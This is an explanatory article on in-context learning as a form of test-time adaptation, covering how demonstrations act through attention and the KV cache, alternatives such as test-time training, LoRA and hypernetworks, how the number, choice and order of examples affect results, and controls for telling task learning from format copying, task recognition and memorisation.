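# In-context learning as test-time adaptation: what examples in the prompt do for few-shot reasoning and what they cost

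## What it means to adapt a model with examples in the prompt

In-context learning (ICL) changes how a language model behaves on a task by placing solved examples in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. Each example, called a demonstration, shows an input with its output, and sometimes the working between them. Someone who wants a model to label customer complaints, or to follow an unusual rule for editing lists, can write out a few solved cases, add the new case at the end and let the model continue the text. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, changes the weights through further training before the model is used on the task.

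A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. This computation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Pre-training on a huge body of text sets the weights through gradient steps, small adjustments that each make the text's actual next tokens a little more probable. Most people who use a finished model never change its weights and supply only the prompt, the text that the model continues.

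ICL has a short formula. Take k demonstrations, with inputs x₁ to xₖ and outputs y₁ to yₖ, and a new input x_query. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, write the model's answer ŷ as a sample from a probability distribution, here with the new input labelled as the query:

ŷ ~ LM(· | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x_query)

LM is the model with its weights fixed, the dot stands for any possible answer, and the bar means "given". Adding, removing or reordering demonstrations changes only what is to the right of the bar and, as a result, the probability of each answer.

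A toy task makes this concrete. Suppose the prompt contains two demonstrations,

[3, 9, 4] → [4, 3]

[7, 2, 5] → [5, 2]

and then asks for the output that belongs to [6, 1, 8, 2]. One rule that fits is "drop the largest number and reverse the rest", which gives [2, 1, 6]. Another is "drop the largest number and sort the rest downwards", which gives [6, 2, 1]. The two demonstrations cannot separate these rules, because the numbers left over after the largest has gone (3 and 4, then 2 and 5) happen to stand in rising order, so reversing them and sorting them downwards come to the same thing. A third demonstration, [9, 5, 1] → [1, 5], would rule out sorting. Without it, the way the model divides its probability between [2, 1, 6] and [6, 2, 1] depends on habits it acquired in pre-training.

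Many researchers use "in-context learning" more broadly than this. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts any case in which earlier context improves later predictions, including following instructions, playing a role and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. It treats learning from demonstrations as a narrow part of that range, in which the model has to infer a relation shared by several input-output pairs and apply it to a new input. *Nested Learning* (2025) notes that later theory instead narrowed the term to transformers, although the original definition would suit any language model.

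### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

That original definition came from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and made prompting with demonstrations a standard method. Until then, getting good results usually meant fine-tuning a pre-trained model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, with a new dataset for every task. Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They ran GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets in three conditions: zero-shot, with an instruction and no demonstrations; one-shot, with a single demonstration; and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Later models with far longer windows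 allow many-shot prompting, with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was the highest then recorded for a system answering without consulting documents, including fine-tuned systems. The demonstrations added about seven points to the zero-shot score. They helped very little on some other tasks. Even few-shot, GPT-3 stayed close to chance when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Across the benchmarks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models make better use of the prompt.

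### How demonstrations reach the answer

In a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most of its successors, demonstrations can influence the answer only through a mechanism called attention. The model consists of a stack of layers. In each layer, it multiplies every token's current representation by fixed weight matrices to get three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. For all tokens together, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values and d is the length of the vectors. In the list task, attention carries information from the tokens of the two solved lists to the tokens of [6, 1, 8, 2] and the arrow after them in each layer.

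A model produces an answer, a process called inference, in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens in one pass. During decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, and each new token attends to the prompt and the answer so far. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change during decoding, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache, which *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) describes as a way to avoid redundant computation. ICL also happens in this cache. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) call it the model's working memory because it determines what later tokens can access. When the model starts to answer the list task, only the keys and values of the two demonstrations remain.

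ICL is convenient because the adaptation exists only in the cache. Clearing the cache returns the model to its original state, ready for a different task. The main drawback is that the demonstrations have to be in the cache for every query, where they take up memory and add computation at both stages of inference. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) call ICL "transient and memory-intensive", and much of the work on alternatives tries to fix one or both of those properties.

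### Three places to make the change

ICL is one form of test-time adaptation, which covers any change to a model's behaviour after deployment in response to a task or query. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, use the term only for changes that leave the weights fixed, while other researchers include methods that alter them. Under the broader definition, the change can be made in three places.

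The prompt is the simplest. Demonstrations go in as text, and the model's ordinary processing does the rest.

The second place a model can adapt is in its weights, which are updated by gradient steps. Fine-tuning takes these steps before the model is used on the task. Test-time training (TTT) takes them during inference, on data from the current task or query, and usually discards the altered weights afterwards. For the list task, TTT would turn the two solved lists into a very small training set, adjust the model on it, and then ask for the output of [6, 1, 8, 2]. The solved lists can also stay in the prompt, and Akyürek and colleagues combine TTT with in-context examples in this way.

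Altering every weight of a large model for each task takes a lot of computation, and storing a full copy of the model for each task is an even bigger problem. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced what has become the common remedy, which is to freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is a square matrix of width d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small. In GPT-3, d is 12,288, so W₀ holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 between them. This pair of small matrices is called a LoRA adapter. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. With rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can swap adapters as tasks change, or add BA into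 W₀ once and run the model at its original speed.

The third place is again the weights, or else the cache, but here a second network predicts the change, so the new task requires no gradient steps. A network that outputs another network's weights, or an update to them, is called a hypernetwork. Charakorn and colleagues built one that processes a document once and outputs a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass. With this adapter, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The hypernetwork is trained beforehand, by gradient descent on many documents, to produce adapters that make the model answer without the document as it would with the document in its prompt. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues also showed that the same design can output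 a compressed KV cache instead of an adapter.

Where a method makes a change and how it computes that change are to some extent separate choices. Gupta and colleagues, for example, keep all the weights frozen and apply gradient steps to the cache, adding a short run of trainable keys and values at every layer. They point out that ICL is the special case in which those keys and values come directly from the demonstrations, without optimisation.

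"Test-time training" (TTT) has a second meaning. In work on long documents, it often refers to a kind of layer that replaces attention. The layer holds a small network and, as each token arrives, takes a gradient step that trains this network to predict the token's value from its key. The network's weights serve as the memory, in place of a list of past keys and values. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, review these layers and propose a related model that keeps training some of its ordinary layers to predict the next token of the text it is given. Both approaches take real gradient steps, but they do so to remember a long text efficiently, and the model needs a special design and special pre-training to take them. TTT in the few-shot sense trains an existing, ordinary model on the demonstrations. Akyürek and colleagues warn in a footnote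 that the two uses are related but distinct.

### Once per task, or afresh for each query

Each of these methods can either adapt the model once for all of a task's queries (per-task adaptation) or start again for each query (per-instance adaptation).

| Where the change sits | Once per task | Afresh for each query |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | One fixed set of demonstrations | Demonstrations chosen to suit the query |
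| The weights, by gradient steps | Fine-tuning, or one TTT adapter for the task | TTT on a single test input |
| The weights or cache, by a trained predictor | One predicted adapter for a document and all questions about it | One predicted adapter for each input |

Upasani and colleagues call the right-hand method in the top row Dynamic ICL. Given a large stock of solved lists, it might prompt the model with other four-number lists for the query [6, 1, 8, 2], and with different examples for a query of ten numbers.

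The bottom right-hand cell is the least familiar. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *MoEGen*. A frozen encoder turns the input into a vector, a router uses that vector to pick two of eight small learned codes, and a hypernetwork expands the codes into the A matrix of a LoRA adapter, while B stays the same for every input. On Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, the system averaged 87.9% over eight commonsense benchmarks, against 80.8% for an ordinary LoRA adapter that is the same for all inputs. Most of that gap closes without adapting to each input, since the best fixed method in the same comparison, which trains selected blocks of the weight matrices, scored 86.8%. The hypernetwork also learned from a large training set, which someone with only a handful of examples does not have.

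### Whether adapting is learning

Calling ICL "adaptation" claims only that the model's answers with the demonstrations in the prompt differ from its answers without them. The word "learning" also suggests that the model has picked up something it did not have before. Brown and colleagues left this question open in 2020. They described a spectrum from recognising a task already met in training, perhaps in another format, to acquiring a skill from scratch, and they suspected that GPT-3's position on it varies from task to task. The ability to translate must come from pre-training, while unscrambling words, or using a made-up word after seeing its definition, is more likely to be a new skill.

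*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) names the two ends of the spectrum and formally distinguishes them. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the look of the inputs and outputs and then applies what it learned in training, regardless of which output goes with which input. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the demonstrations, so the pairing matters. A model that relied on recognition alone would give the same answer for [6, 1, 8, 2] if someone swapped the outputs of the two solved lists. In tests on classification tasks, even small models showed task recognition, and it hardly improved with model size or more demonstrations, whereas task learning improved with both.

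An answer to the list query reveals little by itself about how the model reached it. A model that replies [6, 2, 1] may have inferred a rule from the demonstrations, or it may have seen many sorted lists in pre-training and used the demonstrations only to recognize the task. The reply [2, 1, 6] is just as ambiguous, since reversing a list is also a familiar task.

Researchers disagree about what "learning" means in "in-context learning" (ICL). In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that ICL meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in large-scale tests that it generalises to unseen tasks only to a limited extent, because models rely on regularities in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues use a less demanding standard, under which a model has learned something, however briefly, if it receives a truly new definition and then uses it correctly. Others go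 further and propose that processing demonstrations amounts to a hidden weight update. The difference matters when writing a prompt. If the model is only recognising the task, a wrong output in one of the demonstrations may do no harm, but if it is learning how inputs map to outputs, the same error can teach it the wrong rule.

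## Choosing the examples: how many, which ones and in what order

A demonstration helps when it rules out a wrong way of doing the task. The two solved lists in the previous section fit two rules. Both rules drop the largest number, but one then reverses the remaining numbers and the other sorts them in descending order. Adding [5, 8, 1] → [1, 5] rules out sorting, which would have given [5, 1]. The example [1, 8, 6] → [6, 1] is also correct and takes up just as many tokens, but it fits both rules, so it doesn't show which one the user means.

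Among three-number lists in random order, half distinguish the two rules. Two demonstrations picked at random fail to distinguish them one time in four, and ten fail about one time in a thousand. In this simplified case, careful choice helps most when the prompt is short. Many of the experiments fit this pattern, but real tasks allow far more than two rules, and very long prompts cause other problems.

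### How many

In 2020, GPT-3's small context window largely determined how many examples a prompt could include. After context windows grew, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of prompts with hundreds of examples. *AdapShot* (2026) credits it with showing substantial gains and introducing two ways to reduce the need for labelled data: filling the prompt with model-written solutions (Reinforced ICL) or with unsolved problems alone (Unsupervised ICL). However, *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that on six of that study's eleven benchmarks, accuracy peaked with fewer examples than the maximum tested.

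Upasani and colleagues tested how many examples a prompt can hold before accuracy stops improving. Their main test was Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 classes, such as a lost card or a failed top-up. With Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, accuracy rose with the size of the prompt and appeared to level off at about 50 to 70 examples per class, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. This plateau is uncertain because accuracy with randomly chosen examples still rose from 80.8% to 82.3% between 50 and 70 per class, and they could not test more than 70, which fills the model's window of 128,000 tokens. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did better with small and medium prompts, but the 8B model then caught up, and the 70B model's accuracy dropped at the largest size.

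Most tasks need far fewer examples than that. Upasani and colleagues also ran the 70B model on standard tests with up to 32 demonstrations. The scores below are F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) for DROP, BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) for the two translation tasks, and percentage correct for the rest.

| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
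|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| FDA (information extraction) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE (information extraction) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
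| English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| German to English | 44.8 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The first four examples bring most of the benefit on every task except DROP, where more than half of the gain comes after the fourth example. On ARC-Challenge, the four examples probably helped by showing the model how to write its answer, since the jump is too large to come from new knowledge of science. Translation improves only a little, which Upasani and colleagues attribute to the model having learned the task well in pre-training.

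Upasani and colleagues also tried worked solutions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the solutions, and they kept the 133 that reached the correct answer. The 70B model's accuracy rose with up to four solutions in the prompt, then levelled off and fell. Even 32 solutions took up only 14,700 tokens, so the prompt had not run out of space. Because the solutions came from the same 198 questions as the test, even the early gain is hard to interpret. The researchers call their findings preliminary, which is fair because most of the detailed results rest on Banking77 alone and both Llama models date from 2024.

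Results also vary among newer models. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open Qwen3-14B, with between 16 and 128 worked solutions in the prompt. On questions about detective stories, GPT-5.2 improved from 80.5% to 85.7%. On geometry problems, it stayed between 74% and 76% regardless of the number of solutions. Qwen3-14B improved from 66.2% to 73.1% on the same geometry problems, but all of that gain came after the 64th solution, so testing only up to 64 would have missed it.

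Video generators can also learn from examples in the prompt. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested two commercial models, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, without changing their weights. One test used a colour-scrambling rule invented for the study, so the models could not have seen it in training. Given a complete written description of the rule, Omni 1.1 did no better than leaving the picture unchanged. One example reduced the error, and more examples reduced it further. Both models also improved on most of eight vision and reasoning tasks, although on the reasoning tasks the error often fell and then rose again as examples were added. In predicting where a rolling ball would end up, both models did best with two or three examples. How video models would respond to hundreds of examples is still unknown.

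Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that examples and best-of-N sampling, which generates N attempts and keeps the best, reinforce each other. The error fell as a power of N, and it fell faster when the prompt held more examples. To see how this can happen in the list task, suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time without a certain demonstration and 20% of the time with it. The demonstration adds 19 percentage points for a single attempt. For ten attempts, it raises the chance that at least one is right from about 10% to 89%. Benefiting from this requires recognising the right attempt. Hochlehnert and colleagues picked it by comparing every attempt with the correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what any real selection method could achieve.

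Someone with only a few examples can have a model write more. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 new examples for each task and kept the half that it rated highest. Adding these to the real examples raised the model's average score over 15 datasets from 0.574 to 0.601. The synthetic examples alone gave worse results than the real ones.

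### Which ones

The usual way to choose examples is by their similarity to the new input. KATE, a 2022 method described in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), turns the input and every candidate example into vectors and picks the candidates whose vectors are closest to the input's. Many later methods use this step as a first filter.

For the query [6, 1, 8, 2], the nearest solved lists might be [6, 1, 8, 3] → [3, 1, 6] and [6, 1, 9, 2] → [2, 1, 6]. Either one rules out sorting, but even together they don't rule out "drop the third number and reverse the rest". That doesn't matter for this query, because that rule and the correct one give the same answer. It would matter if the same two demonstrations were used for [8, 1, 6, 2], where the two rules give different answers. Similar examples are efficient for a single query, but each additional near-copy adds very little.

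Results on Banking77 are similar. Upasani and colleagues compared prompts of equal size and found that similar examples gave higher accuracy than random ones in small prompts, but lower accuracy in large ones. Their best result came from the 77 examples most similar to each message. They also tried choosing the most similar examples within each class, with equal numbers from every class. This gave 83.4% with 77 examples, slightly better than the 82.3% from 5,390 random examples chosen without the class requirement, but only 67.4% with 5,390. Dropping the class requirement generally helped, but it leaves some classes with few examples or none, and overall accuracy may not reveal poor results on those classes.

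Other studies have also found that selection matters less as prompts grow. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, also used Banking77 and found that retrieved examples outperformed random ones by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by 4.9 points with 1,500. Baek and colleagues compared several selection methods with random choice on 18 datasets and three models. Choosing for similarity gave a statistically significant improvement in 5 of 54 comparisons, and choosing for variety in 7. However, *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports improvements over random selection in many-shot prompts on nine datasets, so a better method may still help.

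In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined a large block of random examples with the 20 examples most similar to the query. The random block was the same for every query, so the model could reuse its cached keys and values. With up to 200 examples in the prompt, this mixture beat purely random selection on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A version with a more diverse fixed block matched or beat the best other method. Both versions reduced inference computation by up to a factor of ten.

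Similarity to the query is a poor guide to choosing examples for reasoning tasks. Chung and colleagues built prompts from the most similar and the least similar questions and averaged the results over five models. The most similar questions did best on Banking77, but on geometry, number theory and detective stories, either the least similar questions or an unselected set did better. Two geometry problems can share most of their wording but need different methods, and a worked solution that uses the wrong method can mislead the model. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) objects more generally that similarity takes no account of what the model has already learned. An example can be close to the query and still add no new information.

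### In what order

Early models were extremely sensitive to the order of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2021 showing that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. To compare the effects of order and selection in later models, Li and colleagues drew ten sets of examples for each task and tested each set in ten orders. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 1.97 points when they changed the order and 2.25 when they changed the examples. Order had the larger effect for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, while selection clearly mattered more than order on mathematics problems.

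A good order can be found by trial. Li and colleagues scored up to 128 random orders on a development set of labelled examples held back from the prompt, and kept the best. For classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they tested. That figure makes the search look slightly more useful than it is, because the spread in accuracy between orders was about two points, so an average order also came close to the best. The search also worked best with about 250 labelled examples, far more than the handful some users have. An order that worked well on one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another.

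Large prompts are less sensitive to order when the answers are short labels. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. Baek and colleagues found no effect of order. In the Banking77 tests by Upasani and colleagues, accuracy varied by 2 to 3% across ten shuffles. They attribute this to order alone, but their appendix says that the repeats also varied which examples were included, so order may account for only part of the variation.

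With worked solutions, Chung and colleagues found the opposite: the spread between random orders grew as they added more. They argue that a prompt of this kind works like a textbook, in which each example should lead on to the next. To measure this, they turned every demonstration into a vector eᵢ and calculated the angle between each step and the one after it:

θᵢ = arccos[(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) · (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖)]

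A small total means the sequence changes direction gently. Trying every order of 128 examples is impossible, so the method looks for a short, smooth path with an approximate algorithm that takes under a minute on an ordinary processor. On geometry with 16 examples, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.0% to 81.2%.

They then compared the smooth order with a jagged order of the same examples that also kept related ones together. The smooth order did better in every case, which is good evidence that order itself made the difference. The size of the advantage is harder to reconcile with their claim that order matters more in longer prompts. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, the advantage shrank from 7.7 points with 16 examples to 0.6 with 128. Sixteen examples in a smooth order also beat 128 in any order they tried, with a much shorter prompt.

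### How to lay them out

Tokens attend only to what comes before them, so a model that gets the solved lists after [6, 1, 8, 2] has to process the query without using them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) measured a similar effect in 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the answer options came after the passage but a mask prevented the options from attending to it, average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5%. In prompts that put the passage last, repeating the options after it helped. Where to put the block of demonstrations is therefore a separate choice from how to order them. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) studies this choice by moving an unchanged block to different parts of the prompt.

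Video models allow many more layouts, because examples can be separate files, tiles in one picture or successive scenes in one clip. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried 32 layouts for still images, and one example reduced Omni 1.1's error in 31 of them. Four examples reduced it further in 28. Most failures were in tightly packed layouts, where the model mixed up elements of different examples.

### Why the gains level off

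Upasani and colleagues suggest two reasons but test neither. Further examples may be redundant once the prompt has made the task clear, and they may also leave less attention for the new input.

The evidence for redundancy is mostly indirect. Baek and colleagues represented examples as points in space and found that 64 of them usually spanned over 80% of the volume covered by the full dataset. Bertsch and colleagues came closer to testing redundancy by letting demonstrations attend only to others in the same block. With blocks of 50, the model kept 95% of its accuracy on Banking77. This suggests that the model mostly uses the relevant examples when it reaches the new input, rather than combining thousands of examples into one refined rule. If so, once the prompt contains a few relevant examples, more of them can add little.

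Yuan and colleagues tested competition for attention directly. For each attention operation, they split the output into two parts:

output = (1 − λ) · (result from the new input) + λ · (result from the demonstrations)

Here λ is the demonstrations' share of the total attention. Every added token gets some attention, so λ grows with the prompt. Yuan and colleagues then added blank spaces to 100 demonstrations to lengthen the prompt without adding information. Attention to the new input fell, and so did accuracy. A modified attention mechanism ignores unimportant tokens and processes the demonstrations in batches. It raised average accuracy on five tests from 51.3% to 56.1% in one model and from 59.2% to 62.4% in another. Both were older models with seven billion weights, and the first solved only about 10% of GSM8K, so the result may not hold for current models.

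Baek and colleagues found a related effect in larger models. When they ran out of new examples and repeated old ones, performance generally began to fall once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the context window. If the repeated examples were only redundant, performance would have stayed flat, so length itself must lower it.

The share of attention that demonstrations receive does not fully explain their effect, though. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured this share in open models and found no correlation with how much the demonstrations helped. The model that gave them the largest share, 72%, gained 26 points from them on a news-classification task. ICL works through attention to demonstrations, which does harm only when they are irrelevant or misleading. The study is small, with ten usable models and short prompts, so it is weak evidence about prompts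 with thousands of examples.

### Signs of a badly built prompt

The shuffling test that Bertsch and colleagues used is one way to find some faults without labelled test data. It involves reordering the demonstrations, running the same inputs again and counting the answers that change. A high count means that the answers depend on the arbitrary order of the demonstrations.

*Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on two question-answering datasets, the most similar examples gave slightly worse results than random examples or even the least similar ones, possibly because the model copied the answer from the example. Blended scenery in a generated video may be a similar problem.

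A model that gives answers outside the permitted set usually hasn't learned the format. When Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on a task with 151 labels, longer prompts helped partly because the models produced fewer invalid labels. Listing the valid labels might have the same effect with a much shorter prompt.

Many datasets come sorted by label, so it is easy to overlook that the examples in a prompt are in that order. On the same 151-label task, sorting 1,169 examples by label lowered the score of a long-context version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points.

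If labelled test data is available, a lower score with examples than without them is an obvious warning that the examples may be hurting, though a small drop can be due to chance. On Ovcharov's news task, Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.3% without examples and 55.9% with them, a difference of five articles out of 204.

When a task follows a rule, a prompt writer can also check by hand whether all the demonstrations fit the most plausible wrong rule. If they do, the writer can replace one with an example that does not fit it.

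## Checking whether the examples taught the model anything

A rise in accuracy after adding demonstrations shows that they helped, but not how. The model may have learned a new rule from them, or it may have recognised a task it already knew, copied the answer format, or recalled training data. Which of these happened affects how well the model will handle new cases. A model that has only copied the answer format will be no better at an unfamiliar task than it was without the demonstrations, and one that has recalled a public test set may do much worse on a company's private data.

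Each explanation has a control: a changed prompt or test that removes one possible cause of the gain.

| Explanation | What the demonstrations do | Control | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format copying | Show which answers are allowed and how to write them | No demonstrations, but an instruction that fixes the format | Most of the gain appears anyway |
| Task recognition | Identify a task the model learned in pre-training | The same inputs with random labels | Accuracy hardly falls |
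| Recall | Bring out items stored from the training data | Inputs without labels, then newly written test items | The gain survives without labels but disappears on new items |
| Task learning | Teach a new mapping from inputs to outputs | Flipped labels, or a new task with arbitrary symbols | The model gives the flipped answers, or uses the symbols correctly |

### The answer format

Format alone can change a score substantially. De Wynter asked four models whether strings of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros, a task on which guessing scores about 50%. With two examples and no instruction, the models averaged 16%, because replies in the wrong format counted as errors. The best prompt, with 100 examples and an automatically tuned instruction, averaged 80%, but 34 of the 64 points gained only brought the models up to the level of guessing.

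A fair zero-shot baseline therefore lists the permitted answers and tells the model to write nothing else. It also helps to count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones, as de Wynter did in a second analysis. The script that extracts the answers needs checking too, since on GSM8K faulty extraction has made demonstrations look more useful than they were.

### Random labels

The best-known test of task recognition is *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). They compared prompts with no demonstrations, prompts with 16 correctly labelled ones, and prompts with the same 16 inputs and randomly drawn labels. They tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They ran each model in two ways, predicting either the label from the input or the input from the label, and counted each way as a separate model,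 for a total of 12.

Correct demonstrations usually gave much better results than no demonstrations. Randomising their labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on which label went with which input.

Other changes lowered accuracy more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. When the models predicted labels directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. Listing only the inputs, or only the labels, was generally no better than giving no demonstrations. The demonstrations helped these models mainly by showing the kind of text to expect, the set of possible answers and the pattern of an input followed by a label.

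The averages include some large exceptions. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, scored nearly 14 points lower on a dataset of financial news when the labels in its prompt examples were random. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the study, found that systematically wrong labels substantially reduce classification accuracy. Min and colleagues acknowledge this result in a later version of their paper.

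Random labels are also a fairly mild test. With two classes, about half of them are correct, and the incorrect ones do not form another rule the model could follow, as they would if every label were flipped.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the demonstrations and relies on what it learned in training will keep a high score, while a model that follows the flipped labels will fall below 50%.

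Averaged over the tasks, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-following successor to GPT-3, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy barely changed. The GPT-3 models' accuracy did not fall below the level of guessing, which fits the earlier random-label results, since Min and colleagues had tested nothing larger than GPT-3. With 16 demonstrations per class, only the larger or more capable models could override a familiar association.

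A second test replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could no longer rely on what the labels meant. On one task, RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, two of OpenAI's earlier code models stayed near chance, while their successor, code-davinci-002, scored over 80%.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks written as instructions, affected the two tests differently. It improved the scores of Google's PaLM models with "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But the tuned models never fell below chance on flipped labels, whereas the original PaLM went as low as 31%. A chat model that fails the flipped-label test may therefore still be able to learn from pairs that don't contradict a strong association. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this reading. Extra training on tasks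 with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training included none. Arbitrary symbols are therefore the fairer test for most chat models.

### Recalled training data

Public datasets often end up in training data, and demonstrations can make a model reproduce that data. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) split items from four datasets into two parts and asked GPT-4 to produce the second part from the first. They counted exact and near-exact matches as memorised.

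Without demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. It reproduced 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 other items from the same dataset in the prompt, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. Removing the labels made little difference on most datasets, so the inputs alone were enough to make GPT-4 reproduce memorized text.

GPT-4's accuracy at the actual task correlated strongly with this measure on three of the datasets (0.88 to 1.00), but on the fourth, RTE, the correlation was −0.30. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each covers only five prompt sizes, and accuracy and reproduction could both rise with the number of examples without one causing the other.

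Some of the matches may not come from memorization either. In one item from WNLI, the dataset with the highest figure, the first part is "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and the second is "Pete is very successful". After a few similar pairs, a model could write that second sentence without having seen the dataset. The ending of a question that begins "How many cubic feet of space does a" and finishes with a gallon of water is much harder to guess.

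Demonstrations without labels can show that a gain does not come from the labels, but not whether the model saw the test items during training. Newly written test items are better for checking that. If demonstrations improve performance just as much on the new items, the gain cannot come from recalling the public ones.

### Rules the model cannot have seen

Tasks made of random tokens rule out recall almost completely. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave such tasks to several Llama models and to Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. In the easiest task, the model saw a random sequence of ten tokens followed by a target token. The sequence appeared again after ten unrelated tokens, and the model had to supply the target. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights was right at least 98.6% of the time.

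Copying is very simple, and accuracy fell sharply on a task closer to ordinary ICL. Each demonstration showed four random words and then repeated one of them, always from the same position. The model had to pick the word in that position from a new set of four. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.8% when the answer was the first word and 99.1% when it was the last, but only 40.0% for the second and 33.8% for the third. Random guessing among the four words would give 25%.

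Even plain copying was less reliable with rarer tokens. A program that followed the rule "repeat whatever came after this token last time" would work equally well with any token. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but is not a general symbolic procedure.

De Wynter's study covers more complicated rules in nine tasks, including checking paths through mazes and simulating a vending machine, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%. The four models, from 2023 and 2024, reached a best average of 94% at deciding whether a string contained "abcabb", but only 61% at deciding whether one string was the reverse of another, where guessing would score 50%. On seven of the nine tasks, the models needed 50 or 100 examples to reach their best average,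 far more than a typical few-shot prompt contains.

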